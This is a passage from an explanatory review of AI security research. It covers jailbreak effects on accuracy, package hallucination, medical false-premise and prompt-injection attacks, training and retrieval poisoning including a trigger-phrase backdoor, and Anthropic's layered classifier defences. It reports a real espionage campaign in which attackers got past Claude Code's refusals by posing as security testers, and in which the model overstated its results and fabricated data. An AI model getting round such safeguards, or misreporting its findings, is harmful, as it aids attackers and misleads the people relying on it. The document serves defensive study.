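Testers can avoid judging dangerous answers altogether by making a model refuse harmless questions and then jailbreaking it. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, did this with mathematics and multiple-choice biology questions. They made Llama 3.1 models refuse these subjects, either by instruction or by further training, and applied eight kinds of jailbreak. Since every question had a known answer, they could calculate what share of its accuracy a model lost:

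jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model answered, so refusals don't affect the result. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally got 93.9% of grade-school mathematics problems right. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, its accuracy fell by 91%, to about 8%. The largest drop in any of the mathematics tests was 92%.

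Other jailbreaks reduced accuracy very little. Telling the model to ignore its instruction to refuse restored its full accuracy, so the refusals had not damaged its abilities. Retraining the model to answer again also preserved most of its accuracy, as did an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue a long series of examples. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts.

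For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Nikolić and colleagues relied on the model's existing safeguards. They had another model reword mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs, without changing the arithmetic. Because strange wording might itself cause mistakes, they also made a version about subjects such as unicorns and kept only the problems Claude solved in this version. PAIR and a tree-search attack then got answers to more than 99% of the bomb versions, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

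PAIR's poor result seems to contradict Souly and colleagues, who counted it among the most effective jailbreaks, but the two studies measured different things. StrongREJECT rewards convincing detail, while a mathematics problem has one right answer. Rewriting may also distort a mathematics problem more than an open-ended request, because changing one number changes the answer. Some of PAIR's lost accuracy may come from altered questions rather than weaker reasoning. Nikolić and colleagues tried to guard against this by also testing a version that told the attacking model not to change the question.

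### Whether stronger models lose less

Nikolić and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by a similar percentage in larger and smaller Llama models. By contrast, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that Anthropic's more capable Claude models lost less accuracy. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 with its reasoning effort at maximum lost 7.7%. The table gives accuracy on three of the five sets, averaged over the jailbreaks.

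| Model | Hard science questions: normal / jailbroken | Biology knowledge: normal / jailbroken | DNA cloning problems: normal / jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% / 39.1% | 82.2% / 55.1% | 57.6% / 39.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% / 56.6% | 86.4% / 77.8% | 66.7% / 48.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4% / 87.3% | 89.9% / 87.8% | 97.0% / 73.2% |

Jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on every set than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak, so an attacker gains from each new model even if jailbreaking reduces accuracy by the same percentage. The cloning problems are a partial exception to the trend, because Opus 4.6 still lost about a quarter of its accuracy on them. Accuracy generally fell more on tasks that need more reasoning, but five sets of questions are too few to establish a rule.

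The choice of attacks probably explains much of the conflict with *The Jailbreak Tax*. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, which stronger models decode better. Zhu and colleagues used no attacks that need a second model to rewrite the question, the kind that reduced the Llama models' accuracy most. Averages also hide bad cases, such as the disguise that cut Opus 4's accuracy by more than half in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

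Attackers will prefer jailbreaks that barely reduce a model's accuracy. One such jailbreak, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically searches for text that misleads a safety classifier while leaving the question intact. It reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum effort. On three Claude models, it got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifier. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable when they argue for releasing it.

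Their evidence covers only one company's models, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past current classifiers. The questions were also harmless and multiple-choice, and picking an option is easier than writing a complete procedure. In a preliminary test on 30 open-ended biology tasks, nine jailbreaks reduced the score of an agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. However, the agent followed the disguises only part of the time, and a determined attacker might adapt the jailbreaks better.

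### False results in an espionage campaign

A real attack has shown the consequences of such errors. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. They got past its refusals by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting the attack into tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

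Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes fabricated data. It reported obtaining login details that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check all its claimed results carefully. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

The report doesn't give the number of false results or the time spent checking them. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. If that was typical, supervising Claude took much less time than doing the work by hand, though the figures may not include all the checking. It is also unclear whether any of the organisations that escaped did so partly because of false results.

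The campaign also does not show that the jailbreak caused the errors, because Anthropic did not compare Claude's accuracy in the campaign with its accuracy in authorised security tests. Outsiders questioned how much the model had contributed. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said that the attackers "aren't inventing something new here", according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

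### Why wrong answers give limited protection

Some harmful output doesn't need to be correct. Disinformation is deliberately false, and a threatening message can frighten its target even if its facts are wrong. Correctness matters mainly when the attacker wants something that works, such as a program or a laboratory procedure.

Even then, a partly wrong answer can save an attacker time. Suppose a procedure has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that the whole procedure is right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An expert who corrects half of the errors raises the chance to 97.5% per step and about 78% overall. A novice who can't correct any stays at 60%, so errors protect better against novices than against experts. BabyBLUE partly accounts for the usefulness of flawed answers by comparing code that won't run with a reference solution, to judge whether the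 code would still help an attacker substantially.

Testing can replace expertise when feedback is quick. In the example at the start of this section, 20 of the 50 relevant answers were correct, so an attacker who can't tell which ones are right has a 40% chance of picking a correct one. An attacker who tests each answer would find a correct one in 2.5 tries on average, if the chance is the same each time. It may take many more tries if the attacker repeats a single request, because a model that lacks a fact may keep getting it wrong.

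An agent can do some of this testing itself. During the espionage campaign, Claude looked for a response from the target system to check whether its attacks on software flaws had worked. An agent can also expose a false login just by trying it, but there is no such quick test for a laboratory procedure.

A developer has reason to measure both compliance and correctness. A correctness check gives a better estimate of what an attacker could do with today's model. But a jailbreak that gets a useless answer today may get a correct one from a later, more capable model, and a test that counted only correct answers would miss that weakness. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using their check alongside refusal tests.

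## Experiments on factual errors an attacker can predict or cause

A wrong answer from a model hinders an attacker who wants a working procedure, but it can help an attacker who wants someone else to act on the answer. The second kind of attacker can predict errors the model already makes or cause new ones. Predicting errors requires little more than an ordinary account with the model's developer, while causing them usually requires more access. Some of the best-known experiments on causing errors produced nonsense or unhelpful answers rather than false facts.

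### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the source of the repeat rates given earlier, is still the baseline study. The team gave programming tasks to 16 models and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. About half of the tasks were questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The team then checked every package name against lists of what PyPI and npm held in January 2024.

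The commercial models, all from OpenAI, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and the open models invented 21.7%. The lowest rate among the commercial models was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, and the lowest among the open models was 13.63%.

These rates depend on how the team collected the names. Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so for every sample the team also asked the same model, in two separate questions, which packages the code needed and which packages the task needed. This imitates a developer who runs the code, gets an error about a missing package and asks the model what to install. A developer who never asks would probably see fewer invented names. But the measured rates could also be too low, because the team's check would have counted an invented name as real if an attacker had already registered it.

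### Why recurrence matters more than the average rate

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts (about 45% in their later article) and in none of them for 39%.

Suppose that 1,000 developers ask much the same question, and the model invents a package in 5% of its answers, so 50 developers get an invented name. If it invents a different name each time, an attacker who has registered one of the names catches one developer. If it always invents the same name, a single registration could catch all 50, though the average rate is still 5%.

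An attacker can also find out which names recur before registering any. Keeping only the names that appear in all ten reruns removes most of the flukes, since a name with a 74% chance of appearing in each rerun would appear in all ten only about 5% of the time.

The reruns covered only four models and only Python. They also repeated each prompt word for word, so the 43% figure doesn't show how many invented names would recur when different developers describe the same problem in their own words. The figure also applies only to prompts that had already produced an invented name.

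An invented package is often the model's most probable output, so these errors don't seem to be due to chance. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens made them invent packages slightly more often.

### What changed by 2026

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The first three columns of figures give the share of package names that were invented, and the last gives the share of answers with at least one invented name.

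| Model | All names | Python | JavaScript | Answers with an invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% |

The rate for commercial models has changed little in two years. All five 2026 figures fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in the earlier study.

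The large change is in open models. DeepSeek V3.2, the only one in the new test, invented 4.8% of the package names it gave, compared with an average of 21.7% for open models in 2024. But most of the open models in the earlier study had between 1 and 34 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger. The result shows that a leading open model has caught up with the commercial ones, but not whether small models, which many people run on their own computers, have improved. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented 48,330 of the 100,896 packages it named, or 48%.

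In 2024 the models made more errors in JavaScript than in Python, but all five newer models made more in Python. Churilov suggests that Python's less regular naming may now cause more errors, though he did not test this.

The comparison between the two years is approximate. Churilov took names from install commands and the lines of code that load a package, rather than asking the models what to install. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their rates. GPT-5.4-mini returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, which explains how it can have the highest rate per name and the lowest per answer. Churilov also tested the models without search tools and didn't include Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

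His corrections show how much the checking method matters. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%. In November 2026 he checked the names again on the live repositories and removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The most common false alarm came from Python packages that have one name for installation and another in code, such as the image library Pillow, which code refers to as PIL. Modules that come with Python can cause a similar mistake. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* reports that counting those modules as inventions would have raised the average Python rate of its eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Different checking methods could therefore fully account for a gap of a few percentage points between two studies.

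### Names that several models invent

In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented package names each came from only one model. Churilov looked for names shared across models and found 104 that all five he tested had invented, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript.

The shared names are fewer than 5% of the 2,282 different names in his data, but they account for 2,699 (42%) of the 6,363 times a model gave an invented name. On average, each shared name appeared 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a name had to appear at least five times to be on the shared list. But 26 is well above that minimum, so a small number of names turn up across many different prompts. This fills some of the gap left by the word-for-word reruns.

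An attacker who registered a shared name could reach users of all four companies at once. Finding such names is also cheap, since Churilov spent about $1,160 on all five models.

However, an attacker can't register many of the shared names. Four of the JavaScript names are in a namespace where only the Ember project can publish. PyPI also forbids certain names and variants of names. Its security team told Churilov that these rules left 41 names available from an earlier list of more than 100 Python names. People had registered about 1% of all the invented names, shared or not, within roughly six months, though not necessarily with bad intentions.

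Churilov suggests that different models produce the same wrong package names because they were trained on some of the same text, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name. If he is right, one company retraining its model would not remove those names from other companies' models. He didn't trace any name back to its source, so his explanation remains a guess.

### How leading prompts raise the rate

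In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 Python requests they had written. Some were everyday tasks, and others were meant to elicit nonexistent package names, either by mentioning a package that doesn't exist or by asking, for example, for the newest and most capable library for a job. Their software flagged a package name if it was missing from PyPI or if its listing there looked suspicious. The model then got a second attempt, and the researchers counted a failure if that answer also contained a flagged name.

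The failure rate was 28.7% overall, but it ranged from 0% to 10% for groups of routine tasks and from 40% to 73% for groups with the most leading prompts. Some groups had only five prompts, so the individual figures are uncertain, but the overall trend is clear. The effect is smaller in Churilov's data, with rates of 2% to 3% on Stack Overflow questions and about 5% on model-written prompts.

About half of the names flagged in Raj and Sahu's study existed on PyPI, so their figures are not invention rates in the sense used above. The software flagged these packages mainly because their listings showed no maintainers or no link to a code repository, which is also true of some legitimate small packages. The researchers did not check each one. The second attempt, however, tends to lower the figures, because it gave the model a chance to correct itself.

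The model handled direct requests for something false fairly well. In ten requests that named a made-up package, it used the requested name once, chose a similar name three times, and switched to real packages six times. Some of the other leading groups had higher failure rates than this one. When the small model failed, the researchers gave the same request to Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from the same family, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases, often with the same names.

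A slopsquatter doesn't write the victim's prompt, so these results mainly show which developers are most exposed. Suppose that 90% of requests are routine, with a 5% failure rate, and 10% ask for something new or obscure, with a 60% failure rate. The overall failure rate is 10.5%, but more than half of the failures come from the new or obscure requests, so a test made up only of routine tasks would miss them.

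### False details planted in a question

The simplest way to cause an error is to put a false statement in the question. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers wrote fictional patient cases, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. Leading models routinely accepted the made-up detail and explained it, including how to treat conditions that don't exist.

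A newer model did not do better. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, planted one made-up detail in otherwise standard cases, and GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on it in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. (A warning added to the prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%.)

The attacker has to get the false detail into what the model reads. If a doctor types the question, the attacker has to tamper with something the doctor copies from, such as the patient's record. A larger study, reported in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, came closer to this situation by adding one false recommendation to real hospital discharge summaries. It also tested health myths from Reddit and short cases written by doctors, with more than a million prompts run on nine models in total. One false recommendation was for patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold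 milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary advice.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes the 2025 experiment as unlike real-world use on the grounds that planting a false detail is intentional misrepresentation. That objection is fair if the aim is to estimate how often models mislead doctors in ordinary work, since an honest mistake in a record is rarely an invented disease. It matters less for security, where one should expect intentional misrepresentation. Neither Mount Sinai experiment measured how often an outsider could alter a record, which is the open question for security.

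Models can make these errors even when they have the relevant knowledge. Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts* describes models, including GPT-4, that complied with illogical medical requests even though they had the information needed to challenge them. A model can therefore do well on a medical quiz and still accept a user's false premise.

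Prompt injection can also produce dangerous advice, but it is a different failure. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, injected text caused commercial models to give such advice, including recommendations of drugs that are unsafe in pregnancy, in 102 of 108 simulated conversations (94%). Some of the injections included counterfeit research and guidelines. A model that accepts such text may be relying on a false source, following an instruction, or both, so this success rate can't be compared with GPT-5's 65%.

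### Rewordings that keep the meaning

An attacker may be able to cause an error without adding anything false to the question. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, searched for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but lead a model to the wrong answer. They began with 347 multiple-choice questions for which every model tested had ranked the right answer first. One model proposed rewordings, a second rejected those that changed the meaning, and the search kept those that made a particular wrong answer more probable. An attack succeeded if, at least once in 30 tries, the tested model chose a wrong option and gave an explanation that was false or misrepresented the question.

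| Model | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.2% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3 3B | 48.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.5% | 81.2% |

The middle column shows how often the model gave at least one wrong answer in 30 tries with the original wording. Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first on all of these questions, but it still got almost two thirds of them wrong at least once, because the software picks partly at random. Two small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, usually failed on fewer than 10% of questions with the original wording, and rewording added at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. Most of the bad explanations contained factual errors. Questions that need reasoning were easier to attack than those that mainly test recall.

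The study's weak point is its check that the reworded questions kept their original meaning. Liang and colleagues report almost no changes of meaning, but they measured this with the same model that had filtered the rewordings. When two people reviewed a sample of the filter's decisions, one agreed with 77% of its approvals and the other with 68%. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be reasonable answers to a slightly different question.

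The attack also requires unusual access, because the attacker needs the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers. The attacker must then get somebody else to send the chosen wording, or only the attacker will receive the wrong answer. That could happen if people copy a prompt from a website or use an application whose prompts the attacker wrote. The experiment is more convincing as evidence that harmless differences in phrasing can change an answer.

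*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adapted the method to models that answer from a supplied text. One version needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities. In the strongest result, the share of GPT-5-mini's answers that followed the text fell from 72% to 22% on a test called FaithEval.

The drop from 72% to 22% doesn't measure a rise in false statements. The part of FaithEval in this experiment contains deliberately false texts, to test whether a model follows the text it is given instead of what it learned in training, so a model that gives the true answer fails. When Sharma and colleagues sorted the failures that this version caused in commercial models across the three tests, they labelled about 29% as bad reasoning, 23% as refusing or hedging, and only 11% as containing unsupported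 or made-up content. A useless answer can still cause harm, for example if someone needs the information urgently, but it is not a false fact that an attacker can exploit.

### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker puts false material where a developer is likely to collect it, such as on public web pages, and waits for someone to train a model on it. The attacker needs no contact with the victim and no access to the model or to anyone's questions, but can't be sure the material will get past the developer's filters, and the attack may take months to have any effect.

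Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon at NYU Langone, and his team published a test of this in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, they put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data, and harmful completions rose by 4.8%. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens, or a few long books. The rise was modest, but it was in the kind of false medical claims an attacker would want. The poisoned models also scored as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer relying on those would not have detected the problem.

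If an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, the work would grow with the size of the training set. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in a joint study published in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. If a fixed number is enough, larger training sets do not protect a model by diluting the poison.

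But the documents in that study taught models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt, not to state false facts. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. The attack would make a model useless to anyone who used the phrase, but it wouldn't mislead them. False medical claims may need more documents, since the model has to learn something that contradicts the rest of its training text. The medical study shows that a tiny share of poisoned data can produce false claims, and the joint study shows that a fixed number of documents can produce gibberish. Neither shows that a fixed number can make a model of any size state a chosen falsehood. The joint study also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of leading models.

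### Poisoned retrieval

Many applications search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches along with the user's question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, is used partly to reduce factual errors. It also lets an attacker cause errors faster than by tampering with training data, because a planted document takes effect as soon as the search can find it.

The best-known experiment is *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. A planted text must rank high in the search for a particular question and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues added five such texts per question to collections of millions of documents, and the models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection, because the model reads only the few passages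 that the search returns. In the main tests the search returned five passages, so the planted texts could fill all five places.

The attacker chooses the false fact that the model outputs, which makes this the clearest case of a caused error. The attacker must add documents to the collection, which is easy for a public wiki and hard for a company's private files. They also need to guess roughly what people will ask. Writing five texts takes little effort for one valuable question, such as which number to call about a bank account, but attacking a whole subject this way would take many more. Unlike poisoned training data, the false texts stop working once someone finds and deletes them.

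Later work tests whether a model can recognise a bad source. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* gives models an authentic and an altered version of a clinical guideline and asks which is more trustworthy, using 500 hospital cases from 12 areas of medicine. This is easier than facing five false passages with nothing to contradict them, because the model always sees the true version too. The test records which source the model chooses, so a failure is misplaced trust that could lead to a false answer, rather than a false answer itself.

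Other attacks interfere with retrieval. Sharma and colleagues cite work in which small typing errors in the documents make retrieval less effective. The model may then not receive the passage it needs, and could give a false answer if it guesses instead of responding that it lacks the information.

### Why average accuracy does not predict errors under attack

Models answer ordinary questions far more accurately when they can read the answer in a supplied text than when they must recall it from training. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 tests of recall, only one of four leading models, Gemini 3 Pro, answered more than half of the questions correctly. Sharma and colleagues found that commercial models scored at or close to 100% on two tests that supplied the text, one with short passages on general subjects and one with long financial documents.

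Those high scores did not predict how faithful the answers would be after the questions were reworded. The table shows the share of answers to the original questions that were faithful to the text, and the share of those faithful answers that became unfaithful under the attack.

| Model | General: faithful | General: spoiled | Financial: faithful | Financial: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 100% | 10% | 96% | 16% |
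| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 22% | 98% | 25% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 24% | 94% | 25% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 100% | 40% | 98% | 51% |

On the general test, all five models scored perfectly without the attack, yet the attack worked four times as often on MiniMax-M2.1 as on GPT-5-chat. On the financial test, MiniMax-M2.1 scored slightly better than GPT-5-chat without the attack but lost three times as large a share of its faithful answers under it. Each test had only about 100 examples, but gaps of 30 points or more are unlikely to be due to chance.

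An average error rate weights every question equally, but an attacker doesn't pick questions at random. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 questions right, its error rate is 1%. An attacker who can choose the question needs only one of the ten it gets wrong, and can find one by asking all 1,000. An attacker who can change the question, or the documents used to answer it, can also cause errors on the other 990, which the original score doesn't measure.

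Testing a model under attack is more informative, but the result depends on the attack. Sharma and colleagues also adapted PAIR, a jailbreak that repeatedly rewrites the prompt. On the general test, PAIR spoiled 24% of GPT-5-chat's answers and 18% of MiniMax-M2.1's. Of the five models, GPT-5-chat was the most vulnerable to PAIR but the least vulnerable to SECA.

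## Tests of defences against jailbreaks

A defence against jailbreaks can stop nearly every attack in one test and fail completely in another. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past twelve published defences, most of which had blocked almost every attack in their developers' tests. The defences with the best record combine several layers, so that a request has to get past all of them, but skilled attackers have beaten these too.

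### What each layer catches and misses

The input classifier checks each request before the model writes anything and can block it. This works well on plainly harmful requests. But the classifier checks only the request, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past it with requests whose meaning became clear only once the model began working on them.

The next layer of defence is the model's own safety training. In an invitation-only trial, outside testers attacked a protected model. Anthropic then reran a random tenth of their prompts on increasingly protected systems to estimate how much each layer adds.

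| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Model with safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with an input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers, probably because testers had reworded their questions so heavily that they were often no longer asking for anything dangerous. The figures may also understate the value of safety training, because the testers were attacking a model that already had it and had good reason to avoid requests that model would refuse. Other changes to a model, including some that make it more truthful, can also weaken its safety training, so developers need to test refusals again after each change.

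While the model processes a request and writes its answer, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = σ(w · h + b)

In this formula, h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a score between 0 and 1. Anthropic averages the score over neighbouring tokens because one odd word can push it up by accident.

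Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier paper by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, reports that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. But like other classifiers, probes learn from examples and can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic's probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the company's separate classifiers did. Using a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which most companies that build products on another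 company's model don't have.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if it becomes harmful. This catches many requests that looked innocent, but it can miss an answer in disguised language, and it can't take back text that the user has already seen. Faults in the surrounding software can also make it fail. In the trial with invited testers, one apparent universal jailbreak worked only because a bug let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

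Finally, the company can review accounts and logs afterwards. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes using more powerful classifiers for this, since no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic also pays up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them. When it learns of a jailbreak, it can use a model to write many variations, then train a new classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier trials, training on variations of the older half cut the success rate of the newer half from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, though deploying it could take days.

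Review can't prevent the first harmful answer, because the attacker has already received it. Anthropic predicted that a highly effective and publicly known universal jailbreak would exist on at most one day in every five to ten.

Review matters most against attackers who automate their attempts. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that an automated attack of the same name got past both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Beating OpenAI's classifier took about 800,000 queries. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone. The attack's many blocked requests would probably have led to a ban on a standard OpenAI account.

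### How a list of rules becomes a classifier

Anthropic calls its classifiers "constitutional" because their training starts from a constitution, a written list of what is allowed and prohibited. The rules on chemical weapons allow explaining the properties of household chemicals but prohibit helping someone purify restricted ones.

A model without refusal training writes requests covering every category in the rules, then answers them. Another model removes any refusals. Software then translates and rewords the examples, and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier can recognise harmful requests that aren't in plain English. A model also generates new attacks, and Anthropic adds ordinary, harmless requests from contractors.

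The list of allowed subjects matters as much as the list of prohibited ones, because without harmless examples close to the boundary, a classifier could learn to flag all chemistry. Written rules also make updates easier, because Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the list and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real cases of misuse.

The output classifier has the harder task because it must classify an answer before it is finished. During training it receives the answer one token at a time and predicts after each one whether the whole answer will be harmful. Later in training, the calculation shifts to using the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in practice, where a single score above the threshold stops the answer.

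### The first trial and the public challenge

In its first large test, reported in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype defence protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part. Anthropic told participants how the system was built and offered up to $15,000 for one technique that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It estimates that they spent about 4,700 hours trying, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

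None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, and nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When Anthropic required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. The best attempts mostly exploited the automated grading, for example with answers that gained points because they were long.

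The prototype, however, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot. That made it impossible to sell, and it is unclear how much of its resistance to jailbreaks came from refusing so much. Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

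For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get a demonstration system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Of the 339 people who got past the first question, four got past all eight, all of them on the last two days. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another had a borderline case. The four needed an estimated 50 hours each on average, and none took less than 33.

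The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have updated them or investigated the accounts involved. But the participants were competing for prize money, and a well-funded group could work for far more than 50 hours.

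### The 2026 version

The system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses a linear probe to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. In a month of real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges. The final score for these exchanges gives a weight of 0.55 to the probe's score and 0.45 to the classifier's. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system can also tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because each one only triggers a second check that the user never notices.

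Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got answers to at least six of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 | 0.073% |
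| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in added computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1%, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

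The gain in security is less certain because the counts are small. If the final design were no better than the earliest one, testers would have found 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The tests also differed in the Claude models protected, the questions and the rewards.

Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design for their comparison, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final design's rate is about a third lower than that, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. Much of the 87% drop therefore probably comes from changes other than the new design, such as where Anthropic set the threshold for blocking.

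In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design. This result needs caution because participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third design either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Probes at Google DeepMind and Reflection AI

Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, where harmful and harmless requests can look almost the same. The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that classified the same requests.

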